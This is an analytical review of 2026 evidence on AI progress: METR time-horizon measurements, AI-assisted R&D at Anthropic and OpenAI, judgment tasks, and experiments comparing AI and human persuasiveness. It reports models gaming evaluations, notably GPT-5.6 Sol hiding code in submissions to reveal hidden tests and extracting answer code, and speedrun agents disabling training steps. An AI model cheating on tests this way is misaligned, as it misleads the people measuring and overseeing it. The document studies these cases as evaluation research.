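This estimate uses only two models, and Opus 4.5's interval is wide. It still suggests that after models left the easy region, the horizon kept growing much faster than the long-run trend of doubling every 196 days, though more slowly than the 89-day figure implies.

The faster growth also began at about the time developers turned to reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Epoch AI looked for the same acceleration in other measures and found it in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check an answer. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark on which models work without external tools. We would expect this if reinforcement learning on checkable tasks caused the acceleration, but Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to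 detect a change with confidence.

### Why the first suite ran out

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it solves. By early 2026, it had too few tasks that models failed. According to its February progress report (METR, 2026), the original calculation used tasks that mostly took contractors eight hours or less. The expanded suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the rest.

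The added long tasks made the estimate for Opus 4.5 more precise. The top of its interval was 4.4 times the estimate on the original suite and 2.3 times on the expanded one. But three months later, the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66. David Rein, a researcher at METR, called the measurement "extremely noisy" when he wrote about that result.

METR gave only a lower bound of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* explains that only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long or longer. Solving one more of those five raises a model's success rate on them by 20 percentage points.

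Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos solved nearly all of METR's tasks only by the 50% standard, and that the tasks would still be demanding at 80% and more so at 95%. He objects that a measure with a 50% pass mark doesn't address reliability, which he regards as the main weakness of generative AI. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview at 4 hours. That is a quarter or less of its 50% horizon, but about nine times Opus 4.5's 27 minutes on the original suite. The tasks that agents can finish reliably are therefore getting longer too, from a much lower starting point.

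GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested before its release in June 2026, cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. Cursor encountered the same reward hacking in training, but here it occurred during measurement.

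Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports what happened when METR tried three ways of scoring the attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 h |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 h (13–11,400 h) |
| Count it as success | over 270 h |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, which equals about a year and a half of progress at a doubling every four months. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours.

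METR said that none of the three was a robust measurement, but it judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals in software and research work. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before METR could publish it.

Counting cheating as failure seems right for this question, because a model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the work. But this rule probably underestimates what the model could do without cheating, since some of those attempts might have succeeded honestly.

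### The update of November 2026

METR's update of 20 November 2026 eases the shortage of long tasks and includes judgment tasks, on which the models did worse. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's account of the results. Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, presumably at the usual 50% success rate. The length of task leading models can complete is still doubling about every 3.6 months.

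That is about 110 days, a little slower than the 89 days METR gave in January for models since 2024 and very close to the 113 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Growth has continued at a high rate, but these figures don't show that it sped up during 2026. Comparisons with the January figures are only approximate because METR has since changed both the tasks and the calculation.

Longer tasks also make it harder to measure how long people take. To time three people on one 40-hour task, METR would have to pay for 120 hours of skilled work, assuming all three finished. Newsroom America describes the human times for the added tasks as estimates. If METR estimates that a job takes a week but a good engineer would finish it in two days, every model that can do the job gets too high a score.

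Fithian had recommended in October interpreting horizons alongside diagnostic plots, especially when a suite grows to include longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues provide diagnostics and robustness checks with the new horizons, along with an appendix on how they estimated difficulty. The working-week figure is still best treated as approximate. It shows that the leading models have moved well past a day's work on tasks of this kind, but it would be hard to distinguish a horizon of a week from one of three days.

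### Is progress at Anthropic speeding up?

Two weeks earlier, on 5 November, METR had published a study of a single developer, Anthropic, after spending 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. The most quoted result concerns Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, the index is estimated to have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

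Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's overall estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, mostly as an assistant to human researchers, but calls that share very uncertain. By a simple calculation from that share, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

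In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure, estimating that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. A researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for a training run to finish.

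Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR's researchers also disagreed among themselves on some points. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a defence by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free access to models.

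The estimate depends on which models and which baseline are used. It was 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document and rose to 1.9 when METR included unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but he finds the acceleration hard to deny once internal models are included.

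METR warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look fast by comparison. Naam suggests that part of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leaders. He also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. That seems to conflict with METR's confidence about training compute, though a company can spend more on experiments and staff without scaling up its training runs any faster.

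The study is compatible with the steady 3.6-month doubling in METR's other update, because the time horizons cover public models from several companies, while the acceleration shows most clearly in Anthropic's unreleased models. If the acceleration is real and lasts, it should appear in the public record during 2027 as Anthropic releases those models or their successors. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but said its view of possible obstacles had changed several times during the study. It also said that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and so may exaggerate the real improvement.

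### Unrealistic tasks and a small human sample

Witkin argues that METR's time-horizon chart is almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace large numbers of skilled workers, because the tasks are contrived and METR's figures for how long they take people come from an "exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers".

METR had already acknowledged much of the criticism of its tasks. Its original paper lists several systematic ways, besides automatic scoring, in which they differ from real work. No task involves other autonomous agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few have penalties for mistakes. An agent repairing a copy of the online shop can break the payment page ten times before it passes the test, but each of those attempts would have turned customers away in the live shop.

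These conditions probably make the tasks easier than real jobs of the same length. When METR announced the measure in 2025, it said that models couldn't reliably handle even fairly low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance, and that it was unclear how the measured progress related to real-world effects.

Witkin thinks METR has been less open about the human sample. Errors in the human times affect the level of the horizon more than its growth. If every human time were five times too long, every model's horizon would be too, including GPT-4's and GPT-6 Astra's, and the doubling time would stay the same. The growth estimate would be wrong only if the error changed with the length of the task. That is a real possibility, since METR timed people on most short tasks but estimated the times for most long ones.

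METR's absolute task lengths could be far off. Naam reports an estimate that an expert in the particular field might finish some tasks up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers whose times METR uses. A task rated at a working week could then take such an expert as little as half a day. METR also averages only the successful attempts, leaving out people who gave up or ran out of time, so the hardest tasks may look shorter than they are for a typical skilled person. These two errors work in opposite directions, but nobody has shown that they cancel out.

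On the same suite, with the same human times, GPT-4 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people three and a half minutes, and GPT-5 did so on tasks that take more than three and a half hours. A biased sample of people can't produce a sixtyfold difference between two models that did the same tasks. The improvement is real for self-contained software work with a checkable result, so Witkin's "almost nothing" goes too far. Witkin is right, though, that the chart can't support forecasts about replacing workers by itself. It also doesn't show how much of the improvement carries over to ordinary work, where Naam's figures from inside OpenAI and Google put the task length for 80% success in minutes.

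## Do the gains carry over to work that no program can check?

The gains carry over only in part. The share of longer tasks that agents finish on their own, among the real research tasks OpenAI's researchers give them, roughly doubled or more between March and October 2026, so autonomous skill has grown outside the benchmarks too. But the tasks that agents finish reliably at OpenAI are much shorter than you would expect from METR's charts. On the few judgment tasks that METR has tested, models still do worse than people or produce work that experts wouldn't use.

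### Code that passes the tests

To find out what automatic tests miss, METR showed repairs that had passed them to the maintainers of the programs being repaired. The repairs were for SWE-bench Verified, which uses tests to decide whether repairs to real open-source programs work. METR's *Notes* reported in March 2026 that the maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the passing repairs by recent agents. If that share held for an agent with a score of 70%, only about 35% of its repairs would be acceptable.

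In the online shop, an agent might fix the payments by pasting the same block of code into three files. The tests would pass, but a maintainer would refuse the change because anyone updating that code later would have to find and edit all three copies. METR limits its warning to agents that get no further prompting or human feedback. A human contributor would normally revise a fix after reading the maintainer's comments, so the result measures agents' first drafts more than the limit of what they can do.

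### METR's judgment tasks

The update that Kinniment and colleagues published in November includes tasks with no automated test. In one, a model designs a new evaluation of what AI systems can do, and METR's researchers grade the design. A useful evaluation has to measure something important at a difficulty where models score differently. A program can check that the evaluation runs, but not that it is useful.

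Press accounts of the results seem to contradict themselves. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that METR calls newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 (released by Anthropic in September 2026), "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal reports both results too, but says in his article's summary that no model cleared the bar.

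Both results can be true if a design can meet the bar without being good enough to use, just as a job applicant's trial exercise can earn an offer without the employer ever using it. Neither account defines the bar, so "borderline above" is not evidence that models now design evaluations METR would run. In a year, the models went from plainly inadequate designs to roughly passable ones, but METR's staff still didn't want any of them.

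The accounts also don't include scores for designs by people. METR's researchers would presumably reject many human proposals too. The task therefore shows that models are not yet useful for this work, but it doesn't measure how far they are behind a competent researcher.

In the other judgment task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. METR had used a related test in September, when it examined Opus 5.5 before release. One of the five tasks listed for that examination, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, uses a dataset of rated conceptual arguments (METR, 2026). The examination was about whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, so METR evidently considers judging arguments relevant to research. METR had access to the model for ten business days, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

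This result also matters for the comparison with persuasion, because a model can write an argument that changes people's minds and still be poor at judging whether the argument is any good. But a developer could probably train a model to judge arguments more easily than to design evaluations. Once people have rated a few thousand arguments, a program can compare the model's ratings with theirs and reward agreement. Evaluation designs have no such answer key, and it may take months of use to learn whether an evaluation was worth building.

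Trends on judgment tasks are hard to measure. METR has only a few of these tasks, and a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" could reflect a large improvement or a small one. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

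### Research projects done by agents alone

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents using Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers, so the agents could not have seen the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

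Two cases are too few to give a success rate. Authors who have already answered a question may be hard on anyone who answers it differently, though they also know the question best. We would expect this outcome if agents can now carry out research but have trouble deciding what is worth doing and what the results mean.

METR has also tested agents on a research problem where checking is easy. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model in as little time as possible, and a clock measures the result. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the record fell from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, over 82 documented improvements. METR compared agents with these volunteers using what it calls the expenditure horizon. This is the budget x at which

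gain from AI(x) = gain from people(x).

The AI is better value than people only below that budget. METR used interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates to calculate that people need about 16 hours for each 1% of extra speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then let agents spend up to $10,000 per run trying to improve the March 2026 record.

The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. People would gain about 1.3% by spending $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, GPT-5.5 gained about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5%. The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle be integrated. He admired one low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5 but described most of the rest as adjusting parameters. Some agents cheated, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

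METR's estimate of the human cost is very uncertain, and The Decoder points out that newer models such as Claude Opus 5 might do much better. Even so, the result counts against the idea that agents lag only where work is hard to check, because the speedrun has one of the clearest measures in AI research and agents still contributed little to it. According to the interviews, people had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, so much of the work is finding a good idea.

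### Paid work and work on screens

When OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance software jobs with real prices, a job's price did not correlate with a model's success rate, according to a note by METR researcher Thomas Kwa (METR, 2026). This casts doubt on using price as a substitute for METR's timed tasks, even though clients usually pay more for longer work. Kwa wrote that he still didn't know why there was no correlation.

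This makes it impossible to compute a useful time horizon from price. If success doesn't fall as the price rises, the fitted curve is flat and never crosses 50%. A model could then fail a $50 job and complete a $5,000 one, and a client could predict little from how long the work should take.

Kwa also showed that horizons depend heavily on the kind of work. They were fairly similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter when a model had to operate a computer by looking at the screen, partly because it perceived the screen poorly. At that ratio, a model that could manage two hours of programming would manage only about one to three minutes of such work. Kwa wrote the note in January 2026, so newer models may have narrowed the difference. A program can often check whether a model filled in a web form correctly, so a lack of checkable results doesn't explain this weakness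 either.

### Tasks that OpenAI's staff give to agents

OpenAI can measure agents on work that its researchers want done. Its *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated how often agents completed research tasks on their own. The first two rows of the table show those estimates, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person. The other rows are roughly calculated from them.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
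|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied length for 50% success | about 50 min | about 2 h 15 min |
| Implied length for 80% success | about 13 min | about 16 min |

The calculation fits METR's kind of logistic curve through the two success rates, treating the groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale. In October the log-odds of success were −0.16 for the shorter group and −0.62 for the longer one. Each doubling of length therefore lowered the log-odds by 0.46, and the curve reaches 50% at

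2.8 h / 2^(0.16/0.46) ≈ 2.2 h.

The task length for 50% success grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. The length for 80% success grew by only about 30%, which implies a doubling time of roughly a year and a half. The 80% figures are less certain because they require extrapolating the curve far beyond OpenAI's two groups.

October's agents succeeded on 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, while March's agents had succeeded on 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks. This comparison doesn't depend on a curve, and it implies that the length of task agents complete at least 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months. The starting point was low, but this is real growth on work that nobody designed as a benchmark.

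Agents were also much better at some kinds of work than others. They succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI calls the overall benefit "jagged" and says that people remain central to its research.

OpenAI published an earlier set of these measurements in September. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. OpenAI changed its method before the November post, so the two sets don't form a single series. The September figure still shows why it matters whether a company counts all successful tasks or only those an agent completed alone.

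OpenAI's researchers find the agents very useful despite the failures. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at public prices, 62% more than in September. The median researcher surveyed would have given up 30% of the team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months. An agent that fails half its tasks can be worth that much when an expert chooses the tasks and recognises bad results. Without the expert, people would act on the bad results too.

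### How far behind is real work?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that figures from inside AI companies contradict the best-known forecasts. He puts the length of task that models can complete with 80% success at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. By his estimate, METR's chart would predict roughly nine hours for OpenAI's current models and six for Google's, which is 33 and 41 times too high. The estimate relies on a rule of thumb that every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index double the task length at 80% success. He finds that *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI takes over its own development, is more than 100 times too high.

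Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict, and Faisal reports Naam's estimate that the gap had roughly tripled since June. A constant gap would not matter much for long, because with task length doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half.

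The size of the gap depends partly on whose working time is used as the measure, since a specialist might be up to ten times as fast as the programmers METR timed. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own experts and the full tenfold difference applies, the remaining gap is only three- or fourfold. Naam treats tenfold as the most this difference could explain, and he is right that it doesn't close the gap, though it could account for most of it.

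Naam's evidence for slow growth also depends on the 80% standard, which is very sensitive to tasks that no agent could complete. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible because the agent lacks access to a file or the researcher asked for something that can't be done. To succeed at 80% of all requests, the agent must succeed at 94% of the possible ones. In log-odds, 94% is twice as far from an even chance as 80%. A model could therefore get much better at hard tasks and hardly move its 80% horizon, which is close to the result of the rough calculation from OpenAI's figures. Naam did adjust OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools, and he says the uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much. Still, a four-month trend at that standard is weak evidence that autonomous skill is growing slowly.

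Other writers drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same autumn's evidence. METR found a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic. Zvi was surprised that this surprised so many people, since Anthropic's own document for Opus 5.5 had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, who now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027 after all.

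The study gives limited support to such forecasts, because METR measured the speed-up on tasks that are easy to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones quotes Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who is herself alarmed, as saying that the debate needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

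Much of the disagreement arises because Naam looks at what agents finish alone, while Zvi looks at how fast a company advances when its researchers use agents. Because Anthropic's researchers use AI mostly as an assistant, their work can speed up a great deal while agents remain unreliable on their own. The Indian Express quotes METR's view that "fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", but that was a forecast. What agents finish alone is more relevant to comparing persuasion with autonomous work.

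### Possible causes of the gap

The cause most closely connected to training is that RLVR can't reward work that no program can score. If this is the main cause, the next generation of models should pull further ahead on checkable tasks. Their judgment would improve only as a side effect, unless developers find a substitute for the program's score, such as expert ratings. Opus 5.5's better evaluation designs could have come from either the side effect or such a substitute.

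OpenAI's breakdown doesn't fully fit this explanation. Agents succeeded at only a quarter of the tasks that involved code for running a model, even though tests can check whether such code is correct and fast. They succeeded at nearly four in five tasks that involved monitoring a training run, which often means judging whether a fluctuation in a graph is worrying. The coding tasks may just have been longer, but checkability alone doesn't predict which work agents do well.

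Unclear goals are another likely cause. A researcher who asks an agent why the new run is slow knows which run she means, how slow is too slow, and what her team has already tried, but the agent may have none of this information. If that is the problem, the same model should do much better with fuller instructions and access to the team's records, and part of the gap could close without new training. A stronger model that still got vague requests would keep failing some short tasks, so its 80% horizon would stay short. Naam's adjustment for ambiguous requests and similar problems brought OpenAI's figure to only 16 minutes. If that adjustment is about right, unclear requests explain just part of the shortfall.

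Real work also depends on other people. An agent may need a colleague to grant access, approve a cost or choose between two designs. Witkin emphasises that METR's original tasks involve no other agents. The next generation of models should therefore make little difference to jobs in which most of the time goes on waiting or negotiating, however well those models program. Companies would gain more there from changing who can approve what. Persuasive skill could also help an agent, since it may have to convince a colleague before it can continue.

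Some work is slow to learn because each attempt is expensive. RLVR needs many attempts at each task. A group of eight attempts at the NanoGPT record, at METR's limit of $10,000 each, would cost up to $80,000, and the model would get a useful signal only if some attempts beat the others by more than random noise. If this explanation is right, agents should improve sooner at research with cheap experiments than with expensive ones, even when a program can check the results of both.

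Finally, benchmark designers choose tasks on which they expect progress. Kwa says that METR, like most of them, mainly builds tasks that models can't yet do but might manage within one or two years. An employee's to-do list covers a wider range, from jobs that models could do long ago to jobs they may not manage for many years. Average success on it should therefore rise more gradually than success on a benchmark, even if models improve at every kind of work.

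## How persuasive are current models compared with skilled people?

In typed conversations with strangers, leading models now change minds more than champion debaters and professional canvassers do. Much of the lead seems to come from how much information a model can deliver in a few minutes, since a model slowed to human pace only matched coached debaters. The effect is large right after a conversation but mostly gone ten months later. The evidence doesn't cover spoken conversations or decisions that require a large sacrifice from the listener.

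### Earlier comparisons

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) give the final results of the ten-minute debates between GPT-4 and members of the public. When GPT-4 had personal facts about its opponent, the odds of the opponent agreeing more with its side afterwards were 81% higher than with a human debater. Without those facts, the odds were 22% higher, with a confidence interval from 16% lower to 77% higher, so GPT-4 may have been no better than a person. They also concluded that the personal facts made GPT-4 more persuasive, but acknowledged in *Author Correction* (2026) that this conclusion came from a calculation error. The difference between GPT-4 with and without the facts isn't statistically significant (P = 0.07).

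Ordinary people were also easy to match. Participants tended to leave the debates more attached to the side they had argued, except when GPT-4 had the personal facts, so neither the human debaters nor GPT-4 without those facts won many people over. But GPT-4 was at a disadvantage too, because it was instructed to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and it wrote less than the people did.

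GPT-4 looked stronger when writing a single message. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested its messages on divisive US political issues against those of human persuasion experts, with 4,955 participants. GPT-4 rivalled the experts overall and beat them on some issues.

A later model did about as well as experienced debaters in live debates. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, in 100 formal debates against 20 experienced debaters, with five raters for each debate. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters. The 51.2% is probably the share of the 500 individual verdicts, since 100 debates can't produce that figure, and a margin of 1.2 points could easily be luck. The raters generally gave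 the model higher marks than people for clarity, confidence and formality, but similar marks for convincingness, evidence and originality.

Human persuaders in such studies may not try very hard, because they often earn nothing extra for succeeding. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) therefore paid their human persuaders for success in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. People took a quiz with two possible answers to each question while a partner argued for either the right answer or the wrong one. They chose the partner's answer 67.5% of the time when the partner was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% of the time when it was a human. Claude's lead was 3.5 percentage points when arguing for the right answer and 10.3 when arguing for the wrong one. People followed truthful human partners 85% of the time, which left Claude less room to do better. Paying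 the human persuaders for success did not close the gap, but they were still members of the public.

### Four experiments with skilled persuaders

The most demanding comparison so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026, revised in November). With support from the UK government's AI Security Institute, they ran four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting the data.

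In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on one of ten UK policy issues, had a typed conversation, and rated their agreement again. Each rating was the average of three questions on a 0 to 100 scale. A web application randomly assigned each person to discuss the issue with an AI persuader or a human persuader, or to discuss a non-political topic with an AI as a control. The control accounts for any shift that comes just from answering the same questions twice. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human. A typical conversation had six turns and lasted 14 minutes.

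The AI persuaders were leading models of the time, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All were instructed to persuade by providing information, the strategy that had changed attitudes most in Hackenburg and colleagues' earlier study of more than 91,000 conversations.

The weakest human opponents were laypeople, 132 recruited at random and 87 through a four-round online persuasion tournament. Another 56 opponents were elite debaters, including competitors from world championships. The debaters chose their issues, researched them in advance, held about five practice conversations each and competed for £1,000 bonuses. For the second experiment, 43 debaters used a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results and see what the AI would have said at key moments. The third experiment used 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who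 had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week ahead.

AI was more persuasive than every group. It moved opinion by an average of 13.9 points in the first two experiments. The debaters' effect was 6.0 points smaller before coaching and 4.1 points smaller after, or roughly 8 and 10 points. The canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points, and AI moved it 5.9 points more than they did.

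The lead over uncoached debaters is 4.6 points when the first experiment is analysed alone and 6.0 when the first two are analysed together. The lead over coached debaters, 4.1 points, also comes from the joint analysis, so it should be compared with the 6.0. That comparison suggests that coaching narrowed the gap by nearly two points.

Individual talent made little difference. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that persuaders within a group varied by a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points. A debater would have to be more than eight standard deviations above average to close a 6-point gap, and no human persuader was more persuasive than AI. However, each debater held only about 18 conversations in the first experiment, too few to measure one person's skill precisely.

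### Slowing the AI down

The AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. To find out how much this mattered, the researchers included an AI in the second experiment that aimed for 51 words per message and a delay of 92 seconds, based on the debaters' averages in the first.

The delay was easy to arrange, because software could hold each message back. Length was harder, because models follow word limits only loosely. The researchers therefore gave each model a new limit every day, using

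next limit = (E − p·M) / (1 − p),

where E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already collected. Suppose a model has averaged 57 words over the first 40% of its conversations. Its next limit is (51 − 0.4 × 57) / 0.6 = 47 words, which would bring its final average to 51 if it complied. The models still went slightly over.

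| Persuader | Words per message | Delay | Points behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 s | 6.0 |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 s | 4.1 |
| Slowed AI | 55 | 92 s | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 s | – |

The slowed AI was as persuasive as the coached debaters. It may still have been slightly more persuasive than debaters without coaching, but that comparison uses results from different experiments.

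Slowing the AI to human pace also cut its effect by only 4.2 points, from 13.9 to 9.7, so it kept about 70% of its effect with less than a fifth of the words per message. At that pace, then, current models argue about as well as champion debaters who have trained against them.

The researchers changed length and speed at the same time, so the test can't separate their effects. Dislike of waiting might also have made people find the slowed AI less convincing, but those who talked to a debater waited just as long.

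### Is the lead skill or volume?

Hackenburg and colleagues think the missing words mattered because they contained information. When they slowed the AI, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. The fit was just as close among the human groups alone. Once the analysis adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between AI and people was too small to distinguish from zero.

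Persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling of claims adds about the same amount. Going from 12 claims to 37 is 1.6 doublings and came with a gain of 4.2 points, or roughly 2.6 points per doubling. This explains how the slowed AI could lose two-thirds of its claims and still keep most of its effect. It also suggests that lengthening messages further would bring diminishing returns.

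People's ratings of their partners fit this explanation. They rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower than the unrestricted one on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned. The gap was only about half as large for feeling understood and for enjoyment.

Two other explanations had less support. Liu and colleagues had suggested that models persuade by expressing more conviction than people. In the newer experiments, AI used fewer emphatic words than human persuaders did, and adjusting for such language didn't reduce its lead. AI also led by 6.0 points in the 71% of human conversations where the persuader reported relying more on stories, shared values or open questions than on facts, so the lead wasn't due to people choosing to rely on facts, where a machine has the advantage.

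The 89% figure describes averages for 13 groups, which are much less noisy than individual conversations, so it is less conclusive than it sounds. The researchers deliberately restricted claims in only one group, the slowed AI, which also used fewer words. Claims predicted persuasion better than word count did when the analysis included both. But the models had instructions to provide information, so the experiments are less informative about how an AI would persuade by other means.

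The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well (R² = 0.75) than the number of all claims (R² = 0.89). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and listeners seemed mostly unable to tell them apart. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inventing statistics therefore seems to do a persuader little harm within a conversation, at least when the listener has no time to check.

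The AI's lead over coached debaters is largely due to faster typing, but there are good reasons to count volume as part of the ability to persuade. Someone who wants to change voters' minds cares mainly about the result. Few people could produce 37 relevant claims about a policy in a quarter of an hour, however fast they typed, because it takes wide knowledge of the subject, or at least an ability to make up plausible claims. METR also doesn't slow models down when it measures their time horizons on software tasks, so speed should count in persuasion too.

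The stronger objection is that this experiment gave an unusual advantage to whoever could write more. Persuaders couldn't paste in text or type while waiting for a reply. These rules kept AI-written text out of the human conversations, but they also prevented debaters from using prepared paragraphs, as a real campaign might. Typing also slowed them down. At an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, a debater could have said nearly 240 words in the 95 seconds it took to write 54. And unpaid readers might not read repeated 294-word messages. AI's lead over experts is probably smaller where persuaders can speak or paste text, or where their audience can stop reading.

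For the same reason, comparing GPT-4 with these models overstates progress. GPT-4 roughly matched laypeople when limited to a sentence or two at a time, whereas the newer models beat champions with no length limit. Letting GPT-4 write more would have produced part of that improvement.

### From opinions to actions

A campaign usually needs people to act as well as agree. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. An AI talked with participants for about seven minutes about a real petition, on topics such as child poverty, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. Participants could then sign by giving their name and email address. Compared with a conversation about a neutral topic, talking with the AI about the petition raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage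 points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

The versions of the AI that changed opinions most weren't the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. With so few versions and strategies to compare, a moderate relationship is still possible. For 15 versions, a correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, so there was little variation for changes in opinion to predict.

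The results for information are more convincing. Telling the AI to give facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of the eight strategies for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 21.2 when the AI helped people plan when and how to act, and 23.7 when it could combine all the strategies. How much people said they had learned strongly predicted changes in opinion but not signatures.

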